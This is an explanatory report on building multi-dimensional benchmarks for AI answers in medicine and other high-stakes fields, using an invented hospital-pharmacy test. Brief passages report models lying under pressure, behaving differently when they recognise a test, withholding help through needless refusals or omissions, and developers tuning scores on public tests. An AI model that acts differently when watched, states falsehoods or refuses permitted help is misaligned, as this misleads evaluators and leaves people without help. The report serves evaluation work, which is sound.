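# Building multi-dimensional benchmarks for AI answers used in high-stakes decisions

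## Why one accuracy score is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and rules for scoring a system's answers. Developers of AI systems publish benchmark results to show progress. Shrivastava (2025) observes in *DICE*, a proposal for judging systems quality by quality, that these results are often the biggest factor when an organisation decides whether to adopt a system and which one. Many benchmarks report a single figure, accuracy, which is the share of questions the system answered correctly. A multi-dimensional benchmark gives separate scores to several qualities, or dimensions, of the same answers. The extra work is most worthwhile where people act on the answers and a bad one can hurt somebody, as in medicine, law, finance and government.

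### How the systems answer and how a test grades them

The systems here are language models, which learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and use them to write an answer piece by piece. This process does not routinely check statements against an authoritative source. *Guiding student use of generative AI in undergraduate pharmacology*, a 2026 review, links this to two familiar faults: answers about medicines can read well but be wrong or incomplete, and some references lead to publications that do not exist.

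Many products therefore add retrieval. A search program finds passages that match the question in a collection of documents, such as product information, guidelines or court judgments. The model then writes its answer from those passages, usually with citations. *DrugRAG* (2025) tests this approach on pharmacy questions, supplying outside drug information without changing the model. Retrieval adds new sources of error, because the search can miss the right document or return an outdated one, and the model can misreport a correctly retrieved passage.

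To grade an answer, a test needs a reference answer that experts have checked and a grader to compare the two. In *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, to be answered in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I don't know" as not attempted. Their grader is a model judge, a language model that grades another system's answers. They chose it because it agreed with human graders better than the three alternatives they tried. Other studies use both model and human graders. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) used two language models and three human experts to check answers about the safety of an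 acne medicine.

Accuracy keeps the first of those classes and throws the rest together.

*Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* tested four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, DeepSeek and Gemini Advanced 2.0) on 240 hospital-pharmacy questions from the Polish state specialisation examination for pharmacists, 120 each from 2018 and 2019. All four got between 83% and 86% right, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so the accuracy score gives a hospital no reason to prefer one over another. But each chatbot got about 34 to 41 questions wrong, and the score doesn't show whether those errors were harmless slips or wrong doses, or whether any answer came with a warning. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, on the Chinese licensing examination for pharmacists, also found good overall results,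 but several models invented drug names, doses or adverse reactions when a question was obscure.

Accuracy also rewards guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the ranking for its 6,000-question benchmark, also reports a net score, which is the number of right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and its published figures work out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. A buyer who went by accuracy alone would choose the system with more than four times as many wrong answers.

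### Three dimensions

Three dimensions cover most of what the person acting on an answer needs to know, and each needs its own scoring method.

Factual reliability is whether the claims in an answer are true, where a claim is a single statement that a grader can check as true or false. Source transparency is whether a reader can trace those claims to their sources. It depends on citation support, which is whether a cited source exists and contains what the answer uses it to show. Honesty under uncertainty is whether the answer indicates when the system lacks the knowledge to answer, or when nobody has it. It includes abstention (declining to answer, or replying that the answer is not known) and calibration (how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove correct). *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tools for auditing language models, also treats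 tracing claims to sources and signalling uncertainty as separate matters.

An invented example shows how each of the three can fail while the other two hold. The current product information for medicine M limits patients over 65 to 20 mg a day, down from 40 mg in the previous edition. Two small studies tested M taken with antibiotic N, and one found extra bleeding while the other found none. A pharmacist asks for the highest daily dose for a 70-year-old woman and whether she can also take N. A good answer gives 20 mg, cites the current product information, and reports that the two studies disagree, citing both.

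Suppose the answer gives 40 mg, accurately cites the previous edition for that dose, and reports the doubt over N. The dose is still twice the permitted one. A second version correctly gives 20 mg and reports the doubt, but it cites a leaflet that contains no dose for older patients, so the pharmacist cannot verify the dose. A third gives the right dose and source but mentions only the study that found no bleeding. All its claims are true and its citations support them, but it leads the pharmacist to think that an open question is settled.

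"Honesty" usually refers to intentions, so the word needs care. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates dishonesty, where a system states what it assesses as false, from incompetence, where it states a falsehood that it assesses as true. It concedes that the concept has no working definition where researchers cannot see the system's assessment. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested for lying under pressure and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. It also criticizes many supposed tests of honesty for actually measuring accuracy. A benchmark for pharmacists can leave intentions aside and test whether the wording of an answer fits the state of the evidence and the system's own record of being right.

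### From one score to several

Early benchmarks such as MMLU used multiple-choice or short factual questions and reported accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) then scored 30 models on accuracy and six other qualities, including calibration. By 2025, some benchmarks focused on a single neglected quality, such as Ren and colleagues' test of lying and Jackson and colleagues' benchmark that penalizes wrong guesses, and a preregistered study had evaluated lawyers' research tools. However, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, while results on safety, fairness and similar qualities remain sparse.

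The 2022 study also contains a good argument for using accuracy alone, because accuracy, fairness and robustness (steadiness when the wording of a question changes) rose and fell together across the models. However, the researchers attributed part of this to how they had measured robustness and fairness. Calibration also did not fit the pattern, since fairer and more robust models were sometimes less well calibrated.

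Newer evidence weakens the case for relying on accuracy alone to measure honesty under uncertainty. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline to answer because they lack necessary information or contain a contradiction. The paper compares four models' answers with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before replying. Reasoning raised all four models' accuracy on the answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points, but lowered the rate at which they declined the others by 9 to 24 points. With reasoning, MiMo V2.5 went from 60% to 74% accuracy on the answerable questions, while the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 82% to 58%.

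### What high stakes change

Lei and colleagues give every question its own penalty for error, L, because a wrong dose can cause an overdose while a slip in a practice algebra problem does little harm. To set the penalties, they had language models compare questions four at a time and pick those where a failure would do the most and the least harm, and human raters checked a selection. A correct answer earns 1 point, as does a refusal where the question calls for one. A wrong answer loses L points, and a needless refusal loses 2.

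If a system has probability p of being right on an answerable question, it scores p − (1 − p)L on average by answering and −2 by refusing. It should therefore answer only when p is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when L is 5 and 94% when L is 50.

Weighting mistakes by their estimated cost can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62%, but Gemini had the higher cost-weighted score (0.82 against 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1). Much of Gemini's lead came from declining 92% of the questions that called for a refusal, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 62%. The costs are judgements, mostly by language models, rather than measurements of actual harm. The result is therefore stronger evidence that accuracy can mislead than that hospitals should choose Gemini.

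Clinical studies with expert graders also suggest that one accuracy score is not enough. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 29 physicians rate 4,249 possible actions in 100 cases drawn from real consultations between doctors. If a doctor had simply followed the system's advice, it could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst, although language models already score near the ceiling on standard tests of medical knowledge. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, argues more generally that a single accuracy number does not separate clinically dangerous errors from clinically equivalent ones.

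Even trained readers can miss bad answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such advice critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. The trial was small. Experience does not seem to solve the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from 2026, describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5% correct on mammograms when a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system, was wrong.

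Patients have even less information for judging an answer. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a ChatGPT user who was hospitalized with bromism, a form of bromide poisoning, after following advice on eating less salt.

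Information about reliability can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, showed one group the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each piece of advice. That group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone, though the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9 points.

A confident error usually does more harm than an admitted gap, because a pharmacist who is told that the system does not know will look elsewhere, while one who is given a wrong answer may act on it. Systems do not reliably warn users that an answer may be wrong. When *What's in a Name?* (2026) asked three models about made-up medicines, between 66% and 98% of the answers that treated the medicine as real expressed no uncertainty.

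However, tentative wording may not be enough. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 scenarios in which a chatbot gave medical advice. They found that a tentative tone made little difference, as participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident anyway. The study was exploratory and measured what people thought they would do. Still, it suggests that adding "possibly" to a wrong answer protects few readers, and that an AI has to admit uncertainty explicitly.

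Withholding help can also cause harm. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher share than for any system's advice. They also found that omissions made up over 80% of the systems' severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) found harm from omitted help in all six models it tested. A benchmark that penalised only wrong answers would favour a system that never answered, so it must also penalise needless caution.

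### An invented test for hospital pharmacists

The running example is an invented test of two invented systems, A and B, which answer hospital pharmacists' questions about medicines. Both systems receive the same 120 questions, of four kinds, and give a short written answer with citations to each. The illustrations here use Medicine M.

| Kind of question | Number | Illustration | A good answer |
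|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | What is the highest daily dose of M for a patient of 70? | Gives 20 mg and a source for it |
| False-premise | 25 | Since the limit for M is the same at every age, what is it for a patient of 80? | Corrects the premise and gives the lower limit |
| Control | 25 | Since the limit for M is lower after 65, what is it for a patient of 80? | Accepts the premise and gives the limit |
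| Unsettled | 20 | Is M safe together with antibiotic N? | Reports that current evidence does not settle it |

A false-premise question contains an untrue assumption, of the kind a tired or misinformed colleague might make. Each has a matching control question with a true premise. The controls expose false challenges, in which a system disputes a true premise. Without them, a system that objected to everything would look excellent. The 20 unsettled questions test whether a system admits that nobody knows the answer yet.

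A single score can hide which kinds of questions a system fails. Suppose two systems each handle 96 of the 120 questions well, so both score 80%. The first accepts 24 of the 25 false premises but handles everything else perfectly, so it is dependable except when a pharmacist starts from a mistake. The second fails 24 of the 50 ordinary questions, so it cannot do the daily work.

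## Choosing, checking and protecting the questions

A benchmark's scores apply only to questions like the ones in it, so a team does better to start with the decision the scores will inform and choose questions to fit it. A team that starts by collecting questions tends to take whatever is easy to find, and then has to guess what the collection measures.

### From the decision to the definitions

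The team should write down who will use the results and for what. In the invented example, the chief pharmacist of a hospital must decide whether her staff may use system A or system B as the first place to look up questions about medicines, with the official product information still at hand. A different decision would need a different test. For example, if patients used the system at home, the questions would have to come from patients, with their misspellings and half-remembered brand names.

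In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union issued the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. This guidance starts by saying that evaluators should decide why they are testing, because the purpose affects the choice of questions, the scoring and the reporting. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, tested whether language models steer home buyers by race. Drawing on that work, its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, concludes that the highest-stakes choices are about what to measure, since even a well-run test can miss the harms that matter. The letter recommends that legal and compliance staff help make those choices.

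The next step is to list the errors that matter. For the pharmacists, the list might include a dose above the limit, a missed interaction, use of a superseded source, an open question presented as settled, and a refusal to answer something that the product information answers plainly. The test needs questions that could expose each error. For example, a test with no elderly patients cannot show that a system overlooks their lower dose limit.

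The people who will use the system are well placed to draw up this list. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes a workshop where a team from Northwestern University asked 23 journalists what a benchmark for news should look like. They identified six uses: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarising, adapting content, background research and fact-checking. They also found that newsrooms differ so much that it would be hard to design one test for them all, and that sharing real material raises problems of confidentiality and cost. Hospitals can expect the same difficulties.

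Once the uses are listed, the qualities still need definitions that graders can apply. The article names accuracy, transparency, accountability and objectivity as values that matter to journalists, but these are too abstract to grade directly. For accuracy, a grader can check whether every figure in the summary also appears in the original report. For the pharmacists' "honesty under uncertainty", the rule could be that an answer to an unsettled question must state that current evidence does not settle it. It helps to add what does not count, such as a general reminder to consult a doctor. A definition needs rewriting if two graders who apply it separately do not usually agree.

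### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers, because nobody can measure a personality trait directly. They call a quality that a test measures indirectly a construct. Honesty under uncertainty and "medical reasoning" are both constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct the test is meant to measure.

Several kinds of evidence bear on it. Content validity is how fully a test covers its subject, so a test of medicines knowledge with no questions on interactions falls short. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles real working conditions, and predictive validity is whether scores forecast later performance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) concentrates on two further kinds, which researchers check by comparing tests with each other. Scores on different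 tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and more closely than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a supposed honesty test ranks systems exactly as an accuracy test does, it is probably just measuring accuracy, as Ren and colleagues complained of many such tests.

A broad label can also cover opposite results. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it emphasised the model's better visual reasoning. The CJR writers found it slightly better at establishing when, where and by whom a photograph was taken. Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, found it significantly worse than one of its predecessors at working out where a photograph was taken. Both tasks come under "visual reasoning", so a newsroom that relied on the label could have chosen the wrong model for its work.

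In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well existing benchmarks deal with these problems. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles, published by six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 articles. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on the results.

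| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compares results with human performance | 32% |
| Samples questions at random, at least in part | 17% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even the first row makes the field look better than it is, because nearly half of the definitions were contested. The exact percentages are uncertain, because most articles had only one main reviewer, and where two people reviewed the same article their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). But the gaps are far too large for reviewers' disagreements to explain. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

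The researchers turned their findings into eight recommendations: define the construct, measure nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for leaks, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. The second is easy to overlook. If a test requires answers in a strict computer format, a system that gives the right dose can fail because of a punctuation error. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately or allowing retries.

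*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier checklist that covers more of the practical work. The researchers interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and derived 46 criteria for the design, implementation, documentation and maintenance of a benchmark. The design criteria include involving experts in the subject, describing the intended users, giving the scores that humans and random guessing would achieve, and explaining how people should not use the results. The researchers then scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion. Average scores were 10.8 for design and 6.2 for implementation, and 17 of the 24 benchmarks had no easy way to reproduce the published results. MMLU, one of the most widely quoted benchmarks at the time, scored lowest, at 5.5.

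A high score on such a checklist does not make a test valid. Reuel and colleagues give every criterion equal weight, so a named contact person counts as much as a clear definition. They also leave construct validity to experts in each field. The pharmacists could use the criteria to catch omissions, but they would still have to argue separately that their questions resemble the work.

### Drawing the questions

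The population is the full range of questions users would ask the system. Many hospital pharmacies keep a record of the questions wards send them. Where no record exists, pharmacists can write down every question they handle for a few weeks. The team then removes patients' details and notes what the record is likely to miss, such as questions staff answered from memory and never logged.

Many benchmarks take questions from whatever source is at hand, which is much easier. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of benchmarks used only readily available data and another 27% used it in part. They show the risk with AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles larger ones. The pharmacist licensing exams used in two studies described earlier may mislead in a similar way, because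 examiners need questions with one defensible answer, and questions that arise on a ward often don't have one.

A random draw from the record avoids this bias but can include too few questions of a rare and dangerous kind. The usual remedy is stratified sampling, in which the team divides the questions into groups and draws from each. Suppose the invented hospital's record holds 2,000 questions, and 6% of them concern pregnancy or breastfeeding. A random draw of the 50 ordinary questions would include about three of these. The team instead draws ten from this group and 40 from the rest.

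It must then correct for having drawn so many. If W is a group's share of real questions and e is the system's error rate in that group, the estimated error rate in use is

W₁e₁ + W₂e₂ + …

with one term for each group. Say a system gets five of the ten pregnancy questions wrong and four of the other 40. The raw error rate is 9 out of 50, or 18%. The weighted estimate is 0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 10%, or 12.4%. The report to the chief pharmacist should contain both the 12.4% and the 50%, although ten questions give only a rough idea of the latter.

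The false-premise questions, their controls and many of the unsettled questions have to be written, because the record won't contain enough of them. The writers should copy the length, abbreviations and tone of real messages. Some questions are also worth asking in two wordings. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) often cope with technical faults but fail when somebody rephrases an instruction without changing its meaning.

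### Questions chosen because systems fail them

A team can also collect questions known to cause trouble, for instance from incident reports or earlier tests in which systems went wrong. CJR similarly recommends that newsrooms build "fail tests" around their own priorities. Such questions find faults efficiently, since a system might answer hundreds of routine questions before it reveals a dangerous gap. But they cannot show how often those faults occur in use.

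Suppose system X answers 1,000 logged questions and gets 50 wrong. If the team builds a test from those 50, X scores 0% on it, despite having answered 95% of the logged questions correctly. If system Y also gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong, but a different 50, it scores 100% on the same test even though it is no more accurate than X. A team comparing two systems should therefore never select questions because one of the systems got them wrong.

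Chance adds another distortion. The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions. In the extreme case, X had a 5% risk of error on every question, and its 50 errors were pure bad luck. If X then took the 50-question test, it would get only two or three wrong, and its developer could announce a large improvement in a system that had not changed.

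It makes sense to use both kinds of question and report them separately. In the invented test, only the 50 ordinary questions come from the hospital's record, so only they can be used to estimate the error rate in practice. If pharmacists start from a false premise in 2% of their real questions, and a system accepts 40% of false premises, this fault produces fewer than one bad answer per hundred questions. Combining all 120 results would make it look about ten times as common, because false-premise questions make up 21% of the test. The fault may still be harmful enough to rule the system out, even if it is rare.

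### Checking the reference answers

Each question then needs a reference answer. For the dose question about medicine M, this would be "20 mg a day", with the edition of the product information, the passage and the date. Two pharmacists should write it independently, without seeing any system's reply, and a third should settle differences. If the experts still disagree, the question is either badly worded or unsettled, and the team should rewrite it, move it or drop it. Reuel and colleagues cite a rule from bioinformatics that the methods under test should not help create the reference. If system A drafted the reference answers, it would have an advantage over system B even where A was wrong.

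Automatic checks can miss faults that people find by reading the material. In NFHA's housing test, the automated scoring missed made-up content and faults in the prompt templates, and NFHA found them only when people audited the raw data. The International Network likewise advises evaluators who adopt an existing benchmark to inspect its questions by hand where possible.

Errors in reference answers distort some dimensions more than others. The Princeton University researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When the answer key was wrong, an agent that confidently did the right thing lost a point and looked overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own success. A hospital that wants to measure calibration therefore needs an especially accurate answer key.

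Wrong reference answers also limit how low an error rate a test can establish. Suppose that 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong and nobody knows which. A system that answered every question correctly would appear to have an error rate of 5%, while one that matched all 100 reference answers would appear perfect despite making five mistakes.

The scores in between are no easier to interpret. Suppose graders mark four of a system's answers wrong. All four could be correct answers to questions with faulty references, so the system's only real error would be on the fifth faulty question, where it matched the wrong answer. Or all four could be real errors on sound questions, and the system could also have matched all five faulty references, making nine real errors. An apparent error rate of 4% is thus compatible with a real rate of anything from 1% to 9%, so the test cannot support a claim that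 the system errs less than 5% of the time. Adding more questions would not help if 5% of their references were also wrong.

A system and an answer key can easily share a mistake. If the expert and the system both relied on the previous edition of M's product information, they would agree on 40 mg. When the team rechecks its key, it should therefore review a random selection of the questions where the system and the reference agreed, as well as those where a good system disagreed with the reference. Reviewing only the disagreements would find errors that lowered systems' scores but miss those that raised them. After any correction, the team should rescore both systems and give the test a new version number.

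### Leakage and tuning

Even a question with a perfect reference answer loses its value if the system was trained on it. Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the web, and it can include published test questions with their answers. Researchers call this contamination, or leakage. The product information itself may be in the training data without harming the test, because the pharmacists want the system to learn it. Contamination becomes a problem when the model can reproduce the answer to a test question but cannot answer a similar one.

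According to Bean and colleagues, leakage is likely even when developers act in good faith. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021. Models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked.

Developers can also gradually fit a system to a public test without training on its questions, by keeping the changes that raise its score and discarding the rest. Selective publication has a similar effect. CJR cites a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, which found that OpenAI, Meta and Google privately tested many versions of their models and released only the best scores. The best score can be higher through luck alone. If a company tries 20 equally good versions on 100 questions, and each version has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the best of them will typically score about 87%.

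The most direct protection is to keep the questions private. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the US government's AI testing centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy explains that the company held the data back because models overfit to widely distributed tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also includes test sets at risk of contamination among the things evaluators may withhold.

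If the hospital keeps its questions secret, outsiders cannot find faults in them. It could publish a few sample questions, its rules for writing them and the number of questions in each group, and let independent pharmacists inspect the rest in confidence. Running the test also discloses the questions to the vendor, because they pass through its computers. Providers differ in how long they keep such data, so the contract should forbid the vendor to store the questions or train on them.

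Makers of public benchmarks have weaker defences. They can encrypt the questions or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. But as Reuel and colleagues point out, nobody can force a developer to look for the string.

Systems with web access can also find a published answer during the test. The International Network recommends turning off internet access unless it is essential. That does not work for systems A and B if searching is part of the product. The team would instead have to keep the questions off the web and check the search logs for pages that reproduce them.

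Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, and in medicine it is necessary anyway. When the limit for M fell from 40 mg to 20 mg, every reference answer that gave 40 mg became an error. Each question should therefore carry a date by which an expert must check it again. However, replacing questions means that scores from different years are no longer directly comparable, since this year's questions may be harder. The team can check whether they are by keeping some questions from one version to the next.

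Evaluators can spoil a test too, by adjusting their instructions to a system until it does well on the same questions they use for the reported score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests setting aside two to five questions for first experiments, then using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final score. This split is only a rule of thumb, since the number of questions in each set usually matters more than the percentage. With 120 questions, it would leave only 24 to 36 for the final score. The hospital would do better to write a few dozen extra questions for practice and keep all 120 for the final test.

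### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when something in the input suggests that they are being tested. Such clues rarely appear in real use, so the International Network treats this as a threat to external validity, which is whether results carry over to real use. A model sometimes writes that it seems to be in a test, and evaluators should report this. A model that doesn't write this may still have recognized the test, and researchers do not yet have a good way to measure that.

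The hospital team should remove clues that a question is a test. Perfect grammar and five lettered options are clues, because messages from a busy ward don't look like that. A run of 25 questions that all contain a false premise is another, so the team should mix the four kinds of question and send each one in a new conversation. If a system corrects a false premise in the test but accepts it from a pharmacist the following week, its score was misleading, even if the experts checked the references carefully.

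### Official guidance and sequestered tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted the most detailed official guidance on such tests. The first public draft of *AI 800-2*, released on January 30, 2026, sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmarks of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the three stages the draft covers: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also invited comments from people who use the results to decide which systems to buy.

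Smith (2026) summarises the draft's main recommendations in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Evaluators should document what they want to measure, how they will use the results, and whether the benchmark measures the target directly or by proxy. They should also report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. The draft describes automated benchmarks as most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Questions about medicines are more structured and verifiable than they are stable, which is another reason to put a review date on each reference answer.

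*AI 800-2* does not appear to be final. NIST took comments until March 31, 2026, and the international guidance of July 2026 still links to the initial public draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) announces a draft on a separate subject, how to measure what AI systems add to people's abilities. In comments on *AI 800-2*, the Princeton University researchers wanted reliability measured alongside capability, with repeated runs of each task. NFHA and its co-signatories asked for stricter standards in high-stakes fields, including healthcare, and for human review and field tests as well as automated scoring.

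The international guidance builds on NIST's draft and adds detail on getting representative performance out of a model. It is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks, and it expressly excludes building new ones. A hospital can use its advice on defining objectives, separating practice questions from final ones and reading transcripts. The checklists by Bean and Reuel and their colleagues are more useful to a hospital writing its own questions.

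NIST has also begun to run tests on data that developers never see. Under the July 24, 2026 road map for its AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE), data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit their systems (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the systems on the data in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Data providers learn how leading models perform on their data without having to release it or build the testing equipment, and model providers can compare their systems with rival systems on questions that none of them has been trained on.

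The programme is still small. It started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos, and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, and language processing is among the intended themes. It warns in its *FAQs* that results on so few datasets should not be expected to carry over to new ones. None of the tests involves answering questions about medicines, so for now the chief pharmacist could copy the arrangement but not use its scores. For example, several hospitals could pool their questions and have an independent body run the systems, which would share the cost and keep the answers from the vendors.

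## Scoring factual reliability

Once the questions and reference answers are ready, the team needs rules for judging how much of each answer is true. A short answer usually contains one fact to check, while a few paragraphs can contain dozens, some true and some false, so short and long answers need different scoring methods.

### Short answers

Graders usually sort short answers into three classes: correct, incorrect and not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sets out this scheme for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even tentatively, so "40 mg, but I'm not sure" is incorrect when the reference answer is 20 mg. Anything else, such as "I don't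 know" or advice to look it up, counts as not attempted.

If C answers are correct, I are incorrect and U are not attempted, then

accuracy = C / (C + I + U)

attempted accuracy = C / (C + I)

Suppose that in the invented pharmacy test a system answers 36 of the 50 ordinary questions correctly, gets 2 wrong and declines 12. Its accuracy is 72% and its attempted accuracy is 95%. A pharmacist needs both figures to know how often the system will give her a correct answer and how likely an answer is to be correct when it gives one. Attempted accuracy is easy to inflate if it is the only score, because a system could get 100% by answering one question correctly and declining the other 49.

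Wei and colleagues also calculated an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a system attempts M of N questions and gets C right, its F-score is 2C / (N + M). One more guess raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A system with an F-score of 40% therefore gains by answering questions on which it has only a 21% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers instead.

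Some of SimpleQA's questions were also faulty. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of them, and estimated from the results that about 3% of the benchmark was wrong or ambiguous. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found further problems, including a lot of repetition. For example, 119 questions were about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept one question per source, removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed, which left 1,000 questions.

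They also favoured questions that leading models got wrong, to keep the test difficult. GPT-4o was one of the three models they used for this selection, and its F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one. Some of that drop may come from the selection rather than the better questions.

Haas and colleagues also tightened the grading. An answer that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted. Numerical answers have an explicit margin of error: small counts must be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. Pharmacists should instead set each margin according to the clinical consequences of an error. For a maximum dose, any figure above the limit is wrong, however close it is.

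The two kinds of accuracy can differ a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 55.3% and Claude Opus 4 only 19.2%, but their attempted accuracy was almost the same, at 55.9% and 54.1%. Claude declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. It gave wrong answers to about 16% of all questions, compared with about 44% for Gemini.

These models worked from memory. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores when models could use tools such as search, so SimpleQA Verified is a weak test of systems that look up documents, as A and B may do. The grader also ignores anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. If the question asked only for the dose, the answer "20 mg a day, and M is safe with antibiotic N" would count as correct, even though nobody knows whether the combination is safe.

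### Long answers, claim by claim

To check everything in a longer answer, graders first have to split it into claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) popularised scoring each claim separately. The researchers asked three systems to write biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each on average, and 40% of their sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so marking whole sentences right or wrong would have lost a lot of detail.

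SAFE, published in 2024, applied the same idea with web searches as the source of evidence. *VeriFastScore* (2025) explains that FActScore and SAFE try to verify every claim, whereas a later method, VeriScore, keeps only claims that a reliable outside source could confirm. With that refinement, the procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information.
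2. Discard claims that nobody can check, such as "this is an excellent medicine", and record how many there were.
3. Compare each remaining claim with a trusted source.
4. Calculate precision, the number of true claims divided by the number checked.
5. Calculate completeness, the share of the necessary information that the answer contains.

Precision alone rewards brevity, since a system can raise it by leaving out anything it is unsure of. "Long-form factuality in large language models", the paper that introduced SAFE, therefore adds a measure of completeness, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number a reader would want, capped at 100%. But this measure counts all supported claims equally. If K is 8, an answer with eight supported claims about tablets and storage counts as complete even if it leaves out the dose. For a high-stakes test, experts should list the essential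 points for each question in advance and count how many the answer includes.

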